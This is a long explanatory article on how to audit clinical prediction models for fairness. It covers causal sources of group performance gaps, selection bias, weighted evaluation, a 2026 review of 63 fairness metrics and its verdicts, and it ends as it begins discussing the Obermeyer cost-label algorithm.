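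*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that, in general, differences in error rates reveal more about the shapes of the groups' risk distributions than about the quality of the decisions. It adds that it is hard to tell from error rates alone whether these differences come from discrimination or from a difference in risk.

Milder versions of this pattern appear in real models. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* describes a model whose predicted number of events matched the observed number among both Black and White patients. Its C-statistic, a measure closely related to AUROC, was 0.712 for Black patients and 0.689 for White patients, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

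The example also shows why an auditor cannot rule out differences between patients as the cause of a disparity just by choosing metrics that do not depend on prevalence. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports on a model that detects an enlarged heart. Across subgroups discovered by an algorithm, the share of cases detected ranged from 10% to 98%, and the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89. Prevalence alone cannot explain such disparities, as the paper concludes, but some subgroups may also contain more borderline cases, which would lower both measures even for an optimal model.

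### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which fairness conditions an optimal model will meet. They compare a group-blind model, which sees only the clinical inputs, with a group-aware model, which also receives each patient's group. They then check two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** patients with the same estimate have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. A model that is calibrated in every group meets this condition.
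- **Separation:** patients with the same label have the same distribution of estimates in every group. This implies equalised odds at every threshold.

In the first two settings below, the inputs help cause the outcome, as high blood pressure helps cause strokes. In the last two, the disease causes the inputs, as a tumour causes a shadow on a scan.

| Setting | What differs between groups | Guaranteed for the optimal group-blind model | Guaranteed for the optimal group-aware model |
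|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input value is | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Outcome shift | The risk at a given input value | Neither | Sufficiency |
| Label shift | Prevalence | Separation | Sufficiency |
| Presentation shift | How the disease appears in the inputs | Neither | Sufficiency |

Age gives a simple example of **covariate shift**. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. About 49% of the Black participants were under 50 when they enrolled, compared with 38% of the White participants. If age were the only input and the risk at each age were the same in both groups, this difference in age would be a pure covariate shift. A group-blind model would then be optimal, because knowing a patient's race would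 add no information about risk. Its error rates would still differ, because the groups would have different mixes of low-risk and high-risk patients.

**Outcome shift.** In the same study, however, a recorded family history of colorectal cancer was associated with 74% higher odds of the disease among White participants but made no difference among Black participants. Zink and colleagues attribute this largely to less reliable records for Black participants, who more often did not know their family history. An algorithm without race as an input underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race improved calibration in both groups. Among the half of participants with the highest risk estimates, it raised the share who were Black from 66% to 74%. The AUROC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611. The inputs were also distributed differently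 across the two groups, so the study combines outcome shift with covariate shift. Pfohl and colleagues call this combination a "complex shift", and the same guarantees hold for it as for outcome shift alone.

**Label shift.** *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of age and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The disease is more common among older people, and under label shift it looks the same on a scan at any age. A group-blind model then has equal error rates across age groups but underestimates risk for older patients and overestimates it for younger ones.

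The earlier example, with a prevalence of 20% in group A and 10% in group B, has this structure. A group-blind model would give all flagged patients the same estimate, 59%, whereas a group-aware model would give the true figures, 67% in group A and 47% in group B. At a 50% threshold, the group-aware model would flag nobody in group B, so its true-positive rates would be 80% in group A and 0% in group B. It is more accurate than the group-blind model but badly fails equalised odds, which the group-blind model satisfies. However, a 50% threshold implies that a false alarm does as much harm as a detected case does good. If that is so, flagging nobody in group B is the better decision, because the flags there would produce 90 false alarms and only 80 detected cases.

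**Presentation shift.** Breast cancer can look different in men and women because of natural differences in tissue density. Jones and colleagues contrast this with an avoidable difference, in which doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease than doctors in another. In both examples the disease may simply be easier to detect in one group, so Jones and colleagues consider performance gaps unlikely to be a meaningful measure of algorithmic bias on their own. (Breast cancer is also far rarer in men, which adds a label shift.)

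None of the four settings guarantees that an optimal model will perform equally across groups on every metric. In practice, a group-blind model can behave like a group-aware one if the patient's group can be predicted from its inputs. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to predict group membership from medical images. The AUROC for predicting sex was at least 0.98 on two collections of chest X-rays but only 0.64 on a collection of retinal photographs. Leaving sex out of the inputs would therefore do little to make a chest X-ray model group-blind.

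### When the evaluation data are a selected sample

Contrary to the assumption so far, the data often do not represent the patients for whom the model is intended, because a patient enters the data only after reaching a hospital, agreeing to take part in a study or receiving a test. This selection bias can invalidate the audit as well as the model.

How much selection bias harms a model depends on what determines who is included in the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that if inclusion depends only on the model's inputs and the patient's group, an optimal group-aware model remains calibrated in the full population. If inclusion depends on the outcome alone, the model is miscalibrated but still meets sufficiency, so patients with the same estimate have the same risk in every group. If inclusion depends on the outcome together with either the inputs or the group, even sufficiency is not guaranteed.

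One of their simulations illustrates the last case. The sample includes 50% of people with the outcome in the first group, 25% of those in the second, and 80% of people without the outcome in each group. Among sampled people whose true risk is 50%, the outcome therefore occurs in 38% of the first group and 24% of the second. An optimal model trained on the sample learns these two figures, and an audit on the same sample confirms them. Only data from outside the sample could show that the model understates the risk for both groups, and more so for the second.

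This particular selection would not change error rates, because it depends only on outcome and group, but it would change predictive values and selection rates. Using a performance-independent metric therefore doesn't avoid the problem when patients are missing from the data entirely. It does help when the patients are present and only their labels are missing. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that statistical parity can then be estimated directly, whereas label-based metrics require some way of filling in the unseen labels.

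In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted who would need a procedure to restore blood flow, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.77. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, the same models predicted serious cardiac events within 30 days with AUROCs between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

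This probably happened because doctors tested patients with normal-looking ECGs mainly when something else worried them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Many of those patients were ill, so a model given only the ECG could learn to treat a normal one as a warning sign. The two sets of AUROCs are not strictly comparable because they use different outcomes, but Schubert and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simulation with a single outcome. Models trained on heart attacks that show on an ECG performed better in untested patients, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.71. The study did not compare demographic groups, but an audit limited to tested patients would have missed the problem in every group.

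Standard corrections for selection bias need either data on the full population or knowledge of everything that influenced inclusion in the sample. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) consider both unrealistic. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, they instead estimate how badly a model could perform in the full population. They first weight the sample to match known population figures, such as the income distribution in a census, and then assume that the remaining causes of inclusion have the worst effect they could. The resulting upper bound applies to the model's average error rather than its fairness, and it depends on identifying those remaining causes correctly.

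### Weighted evaluation

If groups differ in ways that affect performance, an auditor can ask how large the gap would be between groups of similar patients. Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation for this purpose. To audit group B, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Choose a factor to hold equal, which can be the inputs, the label or the model's estimates. The choice should rest on medical knowledge of how the groups differ.
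2. Train a second classifier to estimate, from that factor alone, the probability that a patient belongs to group B.
3. Weight every patient in the whole test population by this probability, so that patients who resemble group B count for more.
4. Compute the performance metric in the weighted population, and compute it again without weights in group B.
5. Subtract the first result from the second, and resample the test data many times to obtain a confidence interval.

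A difference of zero suggests that the chosen factor accounts for the performance gap, while any other result means that it does not fully account for it. The procedure also tests for conditional independence, that is, whether group membership adds information once the factor is held equal. For a group-blind model, holding the inputs equal tests whether patients with the same inputs have the same risk in every group. Holding the estimates equal tests sufficiency.

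For example, suppose both groups contain "clear" patients, half with a risk of 10% and half with a risk of 90%, and "unclear" patients, half with a risk of 40% and half with a risk of 60%. The true-positive rate is 90% for clear patients and 60% for unclear ones. If 80% of group A but only 20% of group B are clear, the true-positive rate is 84% in group A and 66% in group B. Step 2 gives clear patients a weight of 0.2 and unclear patients a weight of 0.8. The weighted population then has a true-positive rate of 66%, the same as group B, so the mix of patients explains the whole gap.

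Suppose that the inputs of unclear patients in group B are uninformative and that all of these patients have a true risk of 50%. Group B's true-positive rate falls to 58%, and the rate in the weighted population falls to 59.6%. The remaining difference of 1.6 points reveals a problem but understates it, because most unclear patients in the population come from group B. Weighting group A alone to resemble group B would give group A a rate of 66%, 8 points above group B's. However, that calculation divides by the probability of belonging to group A, so a few patients for whom this probability is tiny can dominate the result. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023), which Pfohl and colleagues build on, avoids this by giving most weight to the kinds of patients that are common in both populations.

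Weighting by risk requires some overlap in risk between the groups. In the original example, no patient in group A has the same risk as any patient in group B, so weighting by risk would compare each group with itself and always find a difference of zero.

A bad model can also produce a result of zero. Under covariate shift, any group-blind model passes the test that holds inputs equal, even if it fits the data poorly for the kinds of patients who are common in group B. Similarly, in the original example, a useless model that gave everyone an estimate of 50% would pass the test that holds estimates equal. This is one reason to set a minimum acceptable performance as well.

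In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) applied a related method to clinical data. They resampled the test sets from two collections of chest X-rays so that racial groups were equally represented and had similar ages and disease prevalence. They set thresholds to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%.

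| False-positive rate for Black patients | Original test set | Resampled test set |
|---|---|---|
| "No finding", CheXpert collection | 23% | 20% |
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR collection | 25% | 21% |
| Fluid around the lungs, CheXpert collection | 16% | 18% |
| Fluid around the lungs, MIMIC-CXR collection | 15% | 16% |

A false positive for "no finding" means that the model wrongly clears a patient, so the original gap matters clinically. Resampling removed most of it, which suggests that it arose mainly from differences between the patients. Much of the gap in detecting fluid around the lungs remained. In the CheXpert collection, the model still detected 72% of cases among Black patients and 78% among White patients after resampling. Age and prevalence do not explain that difference, and Glocker and colleagues did not establish its cause.

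### Tests on simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues checked their theory on simulated data for each causal setting, with 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing. Each simulation had two groups and a single numerical input.

The simulations show how large the gaps can be for an optimal model. In the presentation-shift simulation, half of each group has the outcome, but the input separates cases from non-cases twice as widely in one group as in the other. Based on the published parameters, the best achievable AUROC is about 0.92 in the group with wider separation and 0.76 in the other. In the label-shift simulation, prevalence is 50% in one group and 10% in the other. An optimal group-aware model has an AUROC of 0.92 in both groups, but at a threshold of 50% it detects 84% of cases in the higher-prevalence group and 46% in the lower-prevalence group. The optimal group-blind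 model detects 72% in both.

The trained models generally behaved as the theory predicts. Adding group membership improved predictions in every setting except covariate shift and an extra setting in which the input nearly revealed the group. Those were also the only two settings in which differences in inputs between groups explained the performance gaps of group-blind models. Group-aware models were calibrated in every setting. Their net benefit improved, but their sensitivity and specificity did not always improve, because one often rose while the other fell.

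The real data came from census surveys in California, not from hospitals. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using about 950,000 records. The other was to predict whether a low-income person had public health insurance, using about 729,000 records. The outcomes varied widely by race and ethnicity. For example, 20% of Hispanic people and 50% of White people in the first dataset earned more than $50,000, and 29% of Asian people and 51% of Black people in the second had public insurance.

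For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions in nearly all groups, and differences in the other inputs did not generally explain the performance gaps. For income, the improvement was smaller and differences in the other inputs explained more of the gaps. The group-blind income model also violated sufficiency for the smallest group, which had 8,910 people. Adding group membership as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the shared model fitted this group poorly because it had so few members.

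These results show that the method can distinguish different kinds of gaps in real data. But nobody knows the true causal structure behind the census records, so the results cannot confirm that the method's explanations are correct.

### The assumption behind the optimal model

All of this assumes that the right goal is to predict the label as accurately as possible for every group. Pfohl and colleagues state this assumption and warn against taking it for granted. They consider it justifiable when patients at higher risk benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone who qualifies. The label must also be free of bias, because if it is a poor proxy or reflects unequal access to care, even the model that predicts it best is predicting the wrong thing.

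Group-aware models can do particular harm when one group is underdiagnosed. Suppose that patients with certain symptoms have a 50% chance of being ill in both groups, but doctors diagnose every case in group A and only 60% of cases in group B. The recorded risk is then 50% in group A and 30% in group B. To an auditor, this looks the same as outcome shift. A conditional independence test would show that group membership adds information, and a developer might respond by adding it to the model. With a threshold of 35%, the new model would flag these patients in group A but not equally sick patients in group B. If the groups were the same size, a group-blind model would estimate 40% for all of these patients and flag them. But the group-aware model would score better on accuracy, calibration and sufficiency, because the audit would use the same faulty records.

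Zink and colleagues found that adding race helped when an input was unreliable. They similarly warn that this remedy may perpetuate disparities in other settings and may not improve predictions if the label is biased.

Jones and colleagues argue that no statistical test can establish whether a difference between groups has a fair or an unfair cause, because both can produce the same patterns in the data. Someone has to judge, from knowledge of the disease and the health system, whether each difference should persist in a fair world. Jones and colleagues favour bias-preserving metrics, such as equal opportunity, when all the differences should persist, as with differences in Alzheimer's disease between age groups. If some should not, for example because a group has been under-diagnosed, they favour bias-transforming metrics such as statistical parity.

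## What a 2026 review of 63 metrics recommends

Choosing between the two kinds of metric is partly a matter of judgement, and each kind includes dozens of formulas. In a review published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2026, Matos and colleagues collected the fairness metrics that appear in the literature on clinical prediction models and judged when each one is justified. They recommend three metrics, each under a particular condition, and advise against several popular ones, including equalised odds.

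### From 820 records to 63 metrics

Matos and colleagues carried out a scoping review, which maps the literature on a topic without pooling the results of individual studies. They searched five databases for papers in English published between January 2014 and October 2024, and screened 820 records. They excluded 644 that did not concern clinical prediction models, did not address fairness or contained no fairness metric. After reading the rest more closely, they kept 19. They added another 23 papers by following up citations, many from outside medicine, for a total of 42.

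The review found 63 formulas in these papers that met its definition of a fairness metric, a measure of how much a model's output discriminates against people based on a sensitive attribute.

| What the metric compares | Example | Metrics found | Proposed for health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance-independent** | | **15** | **3** |
| Estimated probabilities | Mean score parity | 8 | 3 |
| Flags at a threshold | Statistical parity | 7 | 0 |
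| **Performance-dependent** | | **48** | **16** |
| Discrimination (how well the model ranks patients) | AUROC parity | 12 | 5 |
| Calibration | Calibration-error parity | 5 | 1 |
| Overall closeness of estimates to outcomes | Brier score parity | 5 | 0 |
| Part of the four counts at a threshold | Equal opportunity | 18 | 6 |
| All four counts in one figure | Accuracy gap | 7 | 3 |
| Clinical utility at a threshold | Subgroup net benefit | 1 | 1 |

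Of the 63 metrics, 33 depend on a threshold. Several headings in the review's tables of verdicts and examples label performance-dependent metrics "performance-independent". This is evidently a mistake, since the review's text and counts classify them correctly.

The 63 metrics overlap, because several are different summaries of the same group results. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in one group, 80% in a second and 70% in a third. The review lists separate metrics for the lowest rate (70%), the largest difference (20 points), the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest (0.78), the standard deviation (about 8 points) and the standard deviation divided by the mean (about 0.10). An auditor could report the three detection rates instead. Matos and colleagues advise against most of these summaries, which they consider too complex.

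The review says performance-dependent and threshold-dependent metrics predominate because they are easier to compute. That is doubtful for performance-dependent metrics, since counting flagged patients takes less data than counting correctly flagged ones. A more likely reason is that developers already have labels and calculate performance, so splitting the results by group takes little extra work.

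### Three questions for choosing a metric

The review arranges the metrics in a decision tree with three questions.

**Are the patterns in the labels acceptable as a reference?** If so, the recommended metrics are performance-dependent, and otherwise they are performance-independent, for the reasons given earlier.

An audit can examine a model's probabilities or its classifications. Some models show the doctor an estimated risk, while others only flag patients. Mean score parity, for instance, compares the groups' average estimates, whereas statistical parity needs a threshold. For clinical prediction models, Matos and colleagues lean towards metrics based on probabilities because hospitals may use different thresholds.

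**Which aspect of performance matters?** This question arises only if the auditor has accepted the labels. An audit of probabilities can examine discrimination, calibration or overall performance. An audit of classifications can use metrics based on some of the four counts in the confusion matrix, such as the true-positive rate, or on all four, such as accuracy. It can also examine clinical utility, which weighs the benefit of correct decisions against the harm of wrong ones.

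ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, shows how an auditor might use the tree. Surgery generally establishes whether a tumour was malignant, so the labels are a reasonable reference for women who had an operation. Clinicians consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, so auditing the probabilities would be relevant to all of them, while auditing at 10% would inform only those who use that threshold. The auditor could then compare AUROC and calibration between younger and older women, for example. A hospital that uses the 10% threshold could also measure clinical utility there.

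The tree's first question can be hard to answer with a plain yes or no. For prostate biopsy, the label is reliable but may not show unequal access to testing, so Matos and colleagues suggest conditional statistical parity as an additional check. An auditor can therefore follow both branches.

### The verdicts

Matos and colleagues sort the metrics into three levels: "recommended if", "use with caution" and "inadvisable". The table gives the main verdicts.

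| Verdict | Metric | Condition or main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended if** | Conditional statistical parity | No interaction is expected between the legitimate factor and the sensitive attribute |
| | AUROC parity | The auditor pairs it with a calibration metric |
| | Subgroup net benefit | There is a clear clinical-utility rationale |
| **Use with caution** | Statistical parity | The selection rate matters, risk does not differ between groups and the threshold is appropriate |
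| | Mean score parity | Risk does not differ between groups |
| | Gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates | The auditor reports both |
| | Gaps in positive and negative predictive values | The auditor reports both |
| | Gaps in calibration error | The auditor adds a calibration plot for each group and a discrimination metric |
| | Brier score parity | It mixes discrimination with calibration |
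| | Lowest true-positive rate in any group | One small group with an extreme result can decide it |
| **Inadvisable** | Equalised odds | It is unclear how to combine the two error rates |
| | Accuracy gap | A flawed model can score better than a sound one |
| | Parity in the area under the precision–recall curve | It favours groups with higher prevalence |
| | Newer variants of AUROC parity | They have had too little validation |

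Many of these judgements depend on whether the underlying performance measure is "proper". A measure is proper if, on average, only the correct model achieves the best value, and semi-proper if some incorrect models achieve it too. AUROC is semi-proper because it stays the same when every risk estimate is divided by 100. The review therefore strongly recommends a calibration metric alongside it.

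Accuracy is an improper measure because a wrong model can score higher than the correct one. In the earlier worked example, flagging nobody was more accurate in group B than using the model. An accuracy gap also counts all errors equally. If two groups each had 100 errors per 1,000 patients, all missed cancers in one group and all false alarms in the other, the gap would be zero.

The precision–recall curve plots positive predictive value (precision) against true-positive rate (recall) at every threshold. The area under it, AUPRC, is semi-proper, like AUROC, so impropriety alone cannot explain why the review recommends AUROC and rejects AUPRC. The stronger objection is that AUPRC depends on prevalence. In the worked example, the two groups had the same error rates but different prevalence, so positive predictive value was 67% in group A and 47% in group B. Group B's precision–recall curve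 is therefore lower, although the model separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both groups. An auditor who compared the areas would report a disparity that comes entirely from prevalence.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between estimated risk and outcome, has a similar weakness. A model that gave every patient their group's average risk would score 0.16 in a group with 20% prevalence and 0.09 in a group with 10% prevalence. Lower scores are better, so the model would seem to serve the second group better, even though it cannot distinguish between patients within either group. This supports the review's view that Brier score parity is hard to interpret.

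The review also discourages metrics that compare patients across groups, such as xAUROC, because they lack validation. AUROC parity alone can miss a model that ranks sick women below healthy men. Checking calibration as well partly addresses this problem, because if an estimate of 20% corresponds to a 20% risk in both sexes, men and women can be ranked together by estimated risk.

### Error rates, separately and combined

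A later experiment supports the advice to report true-positive and false-positive rates together. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested models that predict death among patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. One intervention, reweighting, brought the false-positive rate close to zero across ethnicity, sex and type of insurance. This left only small gaps between groups, so an audit of false positives alone would have found little to criticise. But the reweighted model had few false positives because it flagged few patients, and it missed most of those who died. Its median true-positive rate across ethnic groups was only about 0.15 to 0.45, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other interventions.

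Matos and colleagues permit auditors, with caution, to check equalised odds by reporting the true-positive and false-positive gaps side by side. They object mainly to merging the two gaps into one figure, because there is no agreed way to do it. *KAISEN* takes the larger gap, while another common metric takes the average. Suppose one model has a 10-point gap in true-positive rates and none in false-positive rates, and a second has 10-point gaps in both, in the same direction. The larger gap is 10 for both models, whereas the average is 5 for the first and 10 for the second. A reader can't tell from either figure whether a group suffers from missed cases or from false alarms.

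The review's other objection to equalised odds is that it conflicts with predictive parity when prevalence differs between groups. This is true, but it counts equally against predictive parity, which the review places in the more favourable "caution" category. The sensible response is to report the true and false positive rates for each group instead of a single equalised odds figure.

Practice has not settled on this. *KAISEN*, from July 2026, still reports the single figure, alongside gaps in AUROC and calibration error. It also warns that only patients with the outcome count in any comparison of true-positive rates, so the precision of the comparison depends on the number of cases in the smaller group, not on that group's total size.

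### When a calibration gap of zero is misleading

The most common single-number measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The auditor sorts a group's patients into bins by estimated risk, then finds the absolute difference in each bin between the average estimate and the share of patients who had the outcome. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. Matos and colleagues warn that it treats overestimation and underestimation alike and that it depends on the choice of bins.

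The first weakness can make an audit fail completely. In the earlier worked example, the model's estimates were about 59% for flagged patients and 4% for everyone else. These estimates were correct for the two groups combined but wrong within each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases predicted (the sum of the estimates) | 169 | 131 |
| Cases observed | 200 | 100 |
| **AUROC** | 0.85 | 0.85 |
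| **Expected calibration error** | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |

Both gaps are zero, so the model passes the review's recommended combination of AUROC parity and a calibration metric, even though it predicts 31 cases too few in group A and 31 too many in group B. A calibration plot of observed frequencies against estimates for each group would reveal the problem, because group A's points would lie above the diagonal and group B's below it. The review lists the requirement for a plot only among its cautions about calibration metrics, but this example suggests that the plot is essential to the recommended pairing.

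The ratio of observed to predicted cases would also reveal the problem here, because it is 1.18 in group A and 0.76 in group B. But this ratio can miss errors within a group. If a model overestimates risk for healthier patients and underestimates it for sicker ones, the errors can cancel and leave a ratio of 1.

The choice of bins can also change the error. Suppose 100 patients have an estimated risk of 2%, another 100 have an estimated risk of 8%, and five patients in each set have the outcome. With ten bins of equal width, all 200 patients fall in the first bin, where the average estimate and the observed frequency are both 5%, so the error is zero. With two bins of 100 patients each, the error is 3 percentage points. *KAISEN* therefore calculates the error with both equal-width and equal-size bins and checks whether the results agree. It also reports the largest error in any bin, since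 an average can hide one badly calibrated range of risk.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating health-care models before deployment, comes close to the review's recommended pairing. It reports the largest AUROC gap between subgroups and each subgroup's expected calibration error, calculated with equal-width bins. In the worked example, it would give the two groups identical results.

### Statistical parity when the labels are in doubt

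The review's advice on statistical parity is hard to follow when an auditor distrusts the labels. In that case, the tree leads to performance-independent metrics, of which statistical parity is the best known. But the review accepts statistical parity only if risk does not differ between groups, and auditors usually judge risk from those same labels.

Evidence from outside the record, such as tests on a random sample of unflagged patients, can resolve the circularity by showing whether the groups are equally sick. But those tests would already provide most of the information the audit needs, and the auditor could use them to estimate how many cases the model had missed.

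Auditors can also avoid the circularity by using statistical parity to prompt an investigation rather than to judge whether a model is fair. In the general recommendations of their 2025 version, Matos and colleagues describe performance-independent metrics this way, as a means to challenge assumptions embedded in past data. For prostate biopsy, they add that known risk factors should explain any difference in selection rates between groups. An unexplained difference may point to an overlooked risk factor or to selection bias in the data. Auditors can use the metric this way without first proving that the groups have equal risk, but someone has to investigate the gap before anyone changes the model.

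Conditional statistical parity, one of the three recommended metrics, has a related problem. Its stated condition is that no interaction is expected between the legitimate factor and the sensitive attribute. In statistics, an interaction usually means that a factor's effect differs between groups. Suppose the legitimate factor is diabetes, which raises the risk of a complication from 10% to 30% in group A but only from 10% to 20% in group B. With a threshold of 25%, a perfectly calibrated model flags people with diabetes in group A and nobody in group B. The model fails conditional statistical parity even though its estimates are right, so the condition sensibly rules this case out.

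Yet the metric can also fail without such an interaction. Suppose the risks without and with diabetes are 10% and 30% in group A, and 16% and 36% in group B, so diabetes adds 20 percentage points in both. With a threshold of 15%, an accurate model flags everyone in group B but only people with diabetes in group A. The 2025 version would have excluded this case because it also required that no "true differences" remain between the groups after accounting for the legitimate factor. The published version omits that requirement, but auditors would do well to keep it, although without reliable labels it is as hard to check as equal risk.

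The review favours the conditional version on legal grounds, describing it as aligned with EU non-discrimination law. It also warns that the four-fifths rule, the 80% guideline mentioned earlier, does not capture the US law on disparate impact.

### Equal performance or a minimum standard

Matos and colleagues argue for a minimum acceptable performance in every group, guided by clinical relevance and known health disparities, rather than the pursuit of equality regardless of the consequences. AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical implications from AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60, even though the gap is the same, because in the second case the model is mediocre even for the better-served group.

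This fits Pfohl and colleagues' finding that the best possible model can perform differently across groups. It fits less well with the review's list, where two of the three recommended metrics measure equality between groups. A model with an AUROC of 0.60 in both groups would count as perfectly fair under AUROC parity. To apply a minimum standard, an auditor would have to report each group's AUROC and decide in advance what value is too low. The review doesn't propose minimum values or a method for setting them.

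A minimum standard also does not settle whether it matters that some groups exceed it by more than others. Matos and colleagues accept that unequal benefit may still be a problem even when every group benefits and the model improves on previous care.

The review also covers metrics based on other ideas of fairness. Worst-group recall, which measures only the lowest true-positive rate among the groups, is linked to John Rawls's theory of justice, in which institutions should do as well as possible for the worst-off. Recall-HEAL gives a model a higher score for performing better in groups with a heavier historical burden of disease. The review advises caution with both. One small group can easily distort worst-group recall, and Recall-HEAL relies on outside data on disease burden, which may be chosen arbitrarily.

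Any standard is hard to apply to small groups, and the review found that fairness metrics are rarely reported with confidence intervals. Groups become smaller still when auditors combine attributes, as they should if an 80-year-old Black woman may face disadvantages that separate audits of age, race and sex would miss. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have the outcome, and divides them by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands. The 40 resulting subgroups have an average of 12.5 cases each. If the model detects nine of 12 cases in one subgroup, its true-positive rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. That interval is too wide to show whether the subgroup meets a minimum of, say, 70%. The review identifies the sample size needed for a fairness evaluation as a largely unaddressed question.

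### How firm the verdicts are

The verdicts are qualitative judgements. Matos and colleagues did not test whether the 63 metrics detect a known bias in simulated or real patients, which they name as future work. One author did the search and extracted the data. Some of the criticisms can be checked with arithmetic, as in the examples above, and these hold up well. Others, such as the claim that a metric is too complex or has an unclear rationale, depend more on taste.

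The review also applies its standard of evidence unevenly. It calls several newer metrics inadvisable because they have not been validated sufficiently in health care, yet it recommends subgroup net benefit, for which it found a single source and which it says needs further empirical evaluation. It makes this exception because the metric accounts for both discrimination and calibration and measures the quality of decisions at a clinically meaningful threshold. That is a good reason to develop the metric, but it isn't evidence that the metric works. The 2025 version recommended it when the main benefit lies in true negatives, whereas the published review recommends it more broadly, when there is a clear clinical-utility rationale.

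Several of the review's main ideas come from its authors' earlier work. Russell co-wrote the paper that divided metrics into bias-preserving and bias-transforming, and another that argued for minimum standards. Van Calster and Collins helped write the guidance on proper performance measures. Agreement among these papers is therefore not independent confirmation.

The review excludes causal fairness metrics, so it does not assess four of the seven bias-transforming metrics that Wachter and colleagues identified. The authors also left "bias", "parity" and "disparity" out of their search terms because the words are used so broadly, and they acknowledge in the 2025 version that they may have missed relevant studies as a result.

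No journal appears to have published a formal reply to the review. In a short public notice, *63 Ways to Measure Clinical AI Fairness*, Monnerat notes that the review is qualitative and limited to articles in English, and asks readers what evidence they would require before calling a clinical model "fair enough".

### What published studies use

A count of proposed metrics does not show how often researchers use them. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness*, the 2024 review described earlier, measured use by counting papers. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) published an expanded version, *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, which extended the search from December 2023 to September 2024. Both versions cover a wider range of medical AI than the review by Matos and colleagues, including many image classifiers.

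| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers included | 272 | 467 |
| Papers on group fairness | 248 | 435 |
| Performance-based metrics | 184 | 346 |
| Parity-based metrics | 84 | 134 |
| Both kinds | 38 | 63 |
| Calibration considered | 9 | 14 |

The share of group-fairness papers using performance-based metrics rose from 74% to 80%, while the share using parity-based metrics fell from 34% to 31%. In both versions, only about one in seven used both kinds of metric, so most studies could not have noticed a conflict between them. Calibration appeared in 3.2% of the group-fairness papers in the 2025 version, so few published audits can have followed the advice to pair AUROC parity with calibration. Equal opportunity and equalised odds were the two most popular performance-based metrics in *Towards Clinical AI Fairness*, but Matos and colleagues reject equalised odds and would report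 equal opportunity only alongside the false-positive rate.

These figures describe researchers who had already decided to study fairness. Reviews of prediction models in general find far less attention to it. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, examined 45 highly cited papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. They expected the COVID-19 papers to do better because that research began after fairness metrics had become well known, but none of the 45 papers evaluated a fairness metric. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that only eight of 121 studies reported performance by subgroup or tried to reduce bias, and 105 did not mention equity.

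The result of zero depends partly on what counts as a fairness metric. Rountree and colleagues note that comparisons of performance across sensitive attributes, such as AUROC by sex or race, were "somewhat common" in the papers they read. Matos and colleagues define a comparison of AUROCs between groups as a fairness metric, AUROC parity. So some of these papers carried out half of a recommended audit without discussing what the differences meant for fairness.

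*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies designed to reduce bias, published up to November 2022. All 35 used group fairness metrics and most reported success, but none had evaluated its method in a real clinical setting. The reported successes are therefore improvements on the chosen metrics in past data, and improving a poorly chosen metric may not help patients.

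## An algorithm that predicted cost accurately and health need unequally

The commercial algorithm mentioned earlier predicted cost, which was a poor label for health need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' later outcomes, which outside researchers can rarely do for a commercial product. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

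### How the algorithm selected patients

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm scored each patient every year, giving 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them.

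The algorithm calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. This was a standard choice. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the label reasonable because the programme aims partly to save money.

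### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

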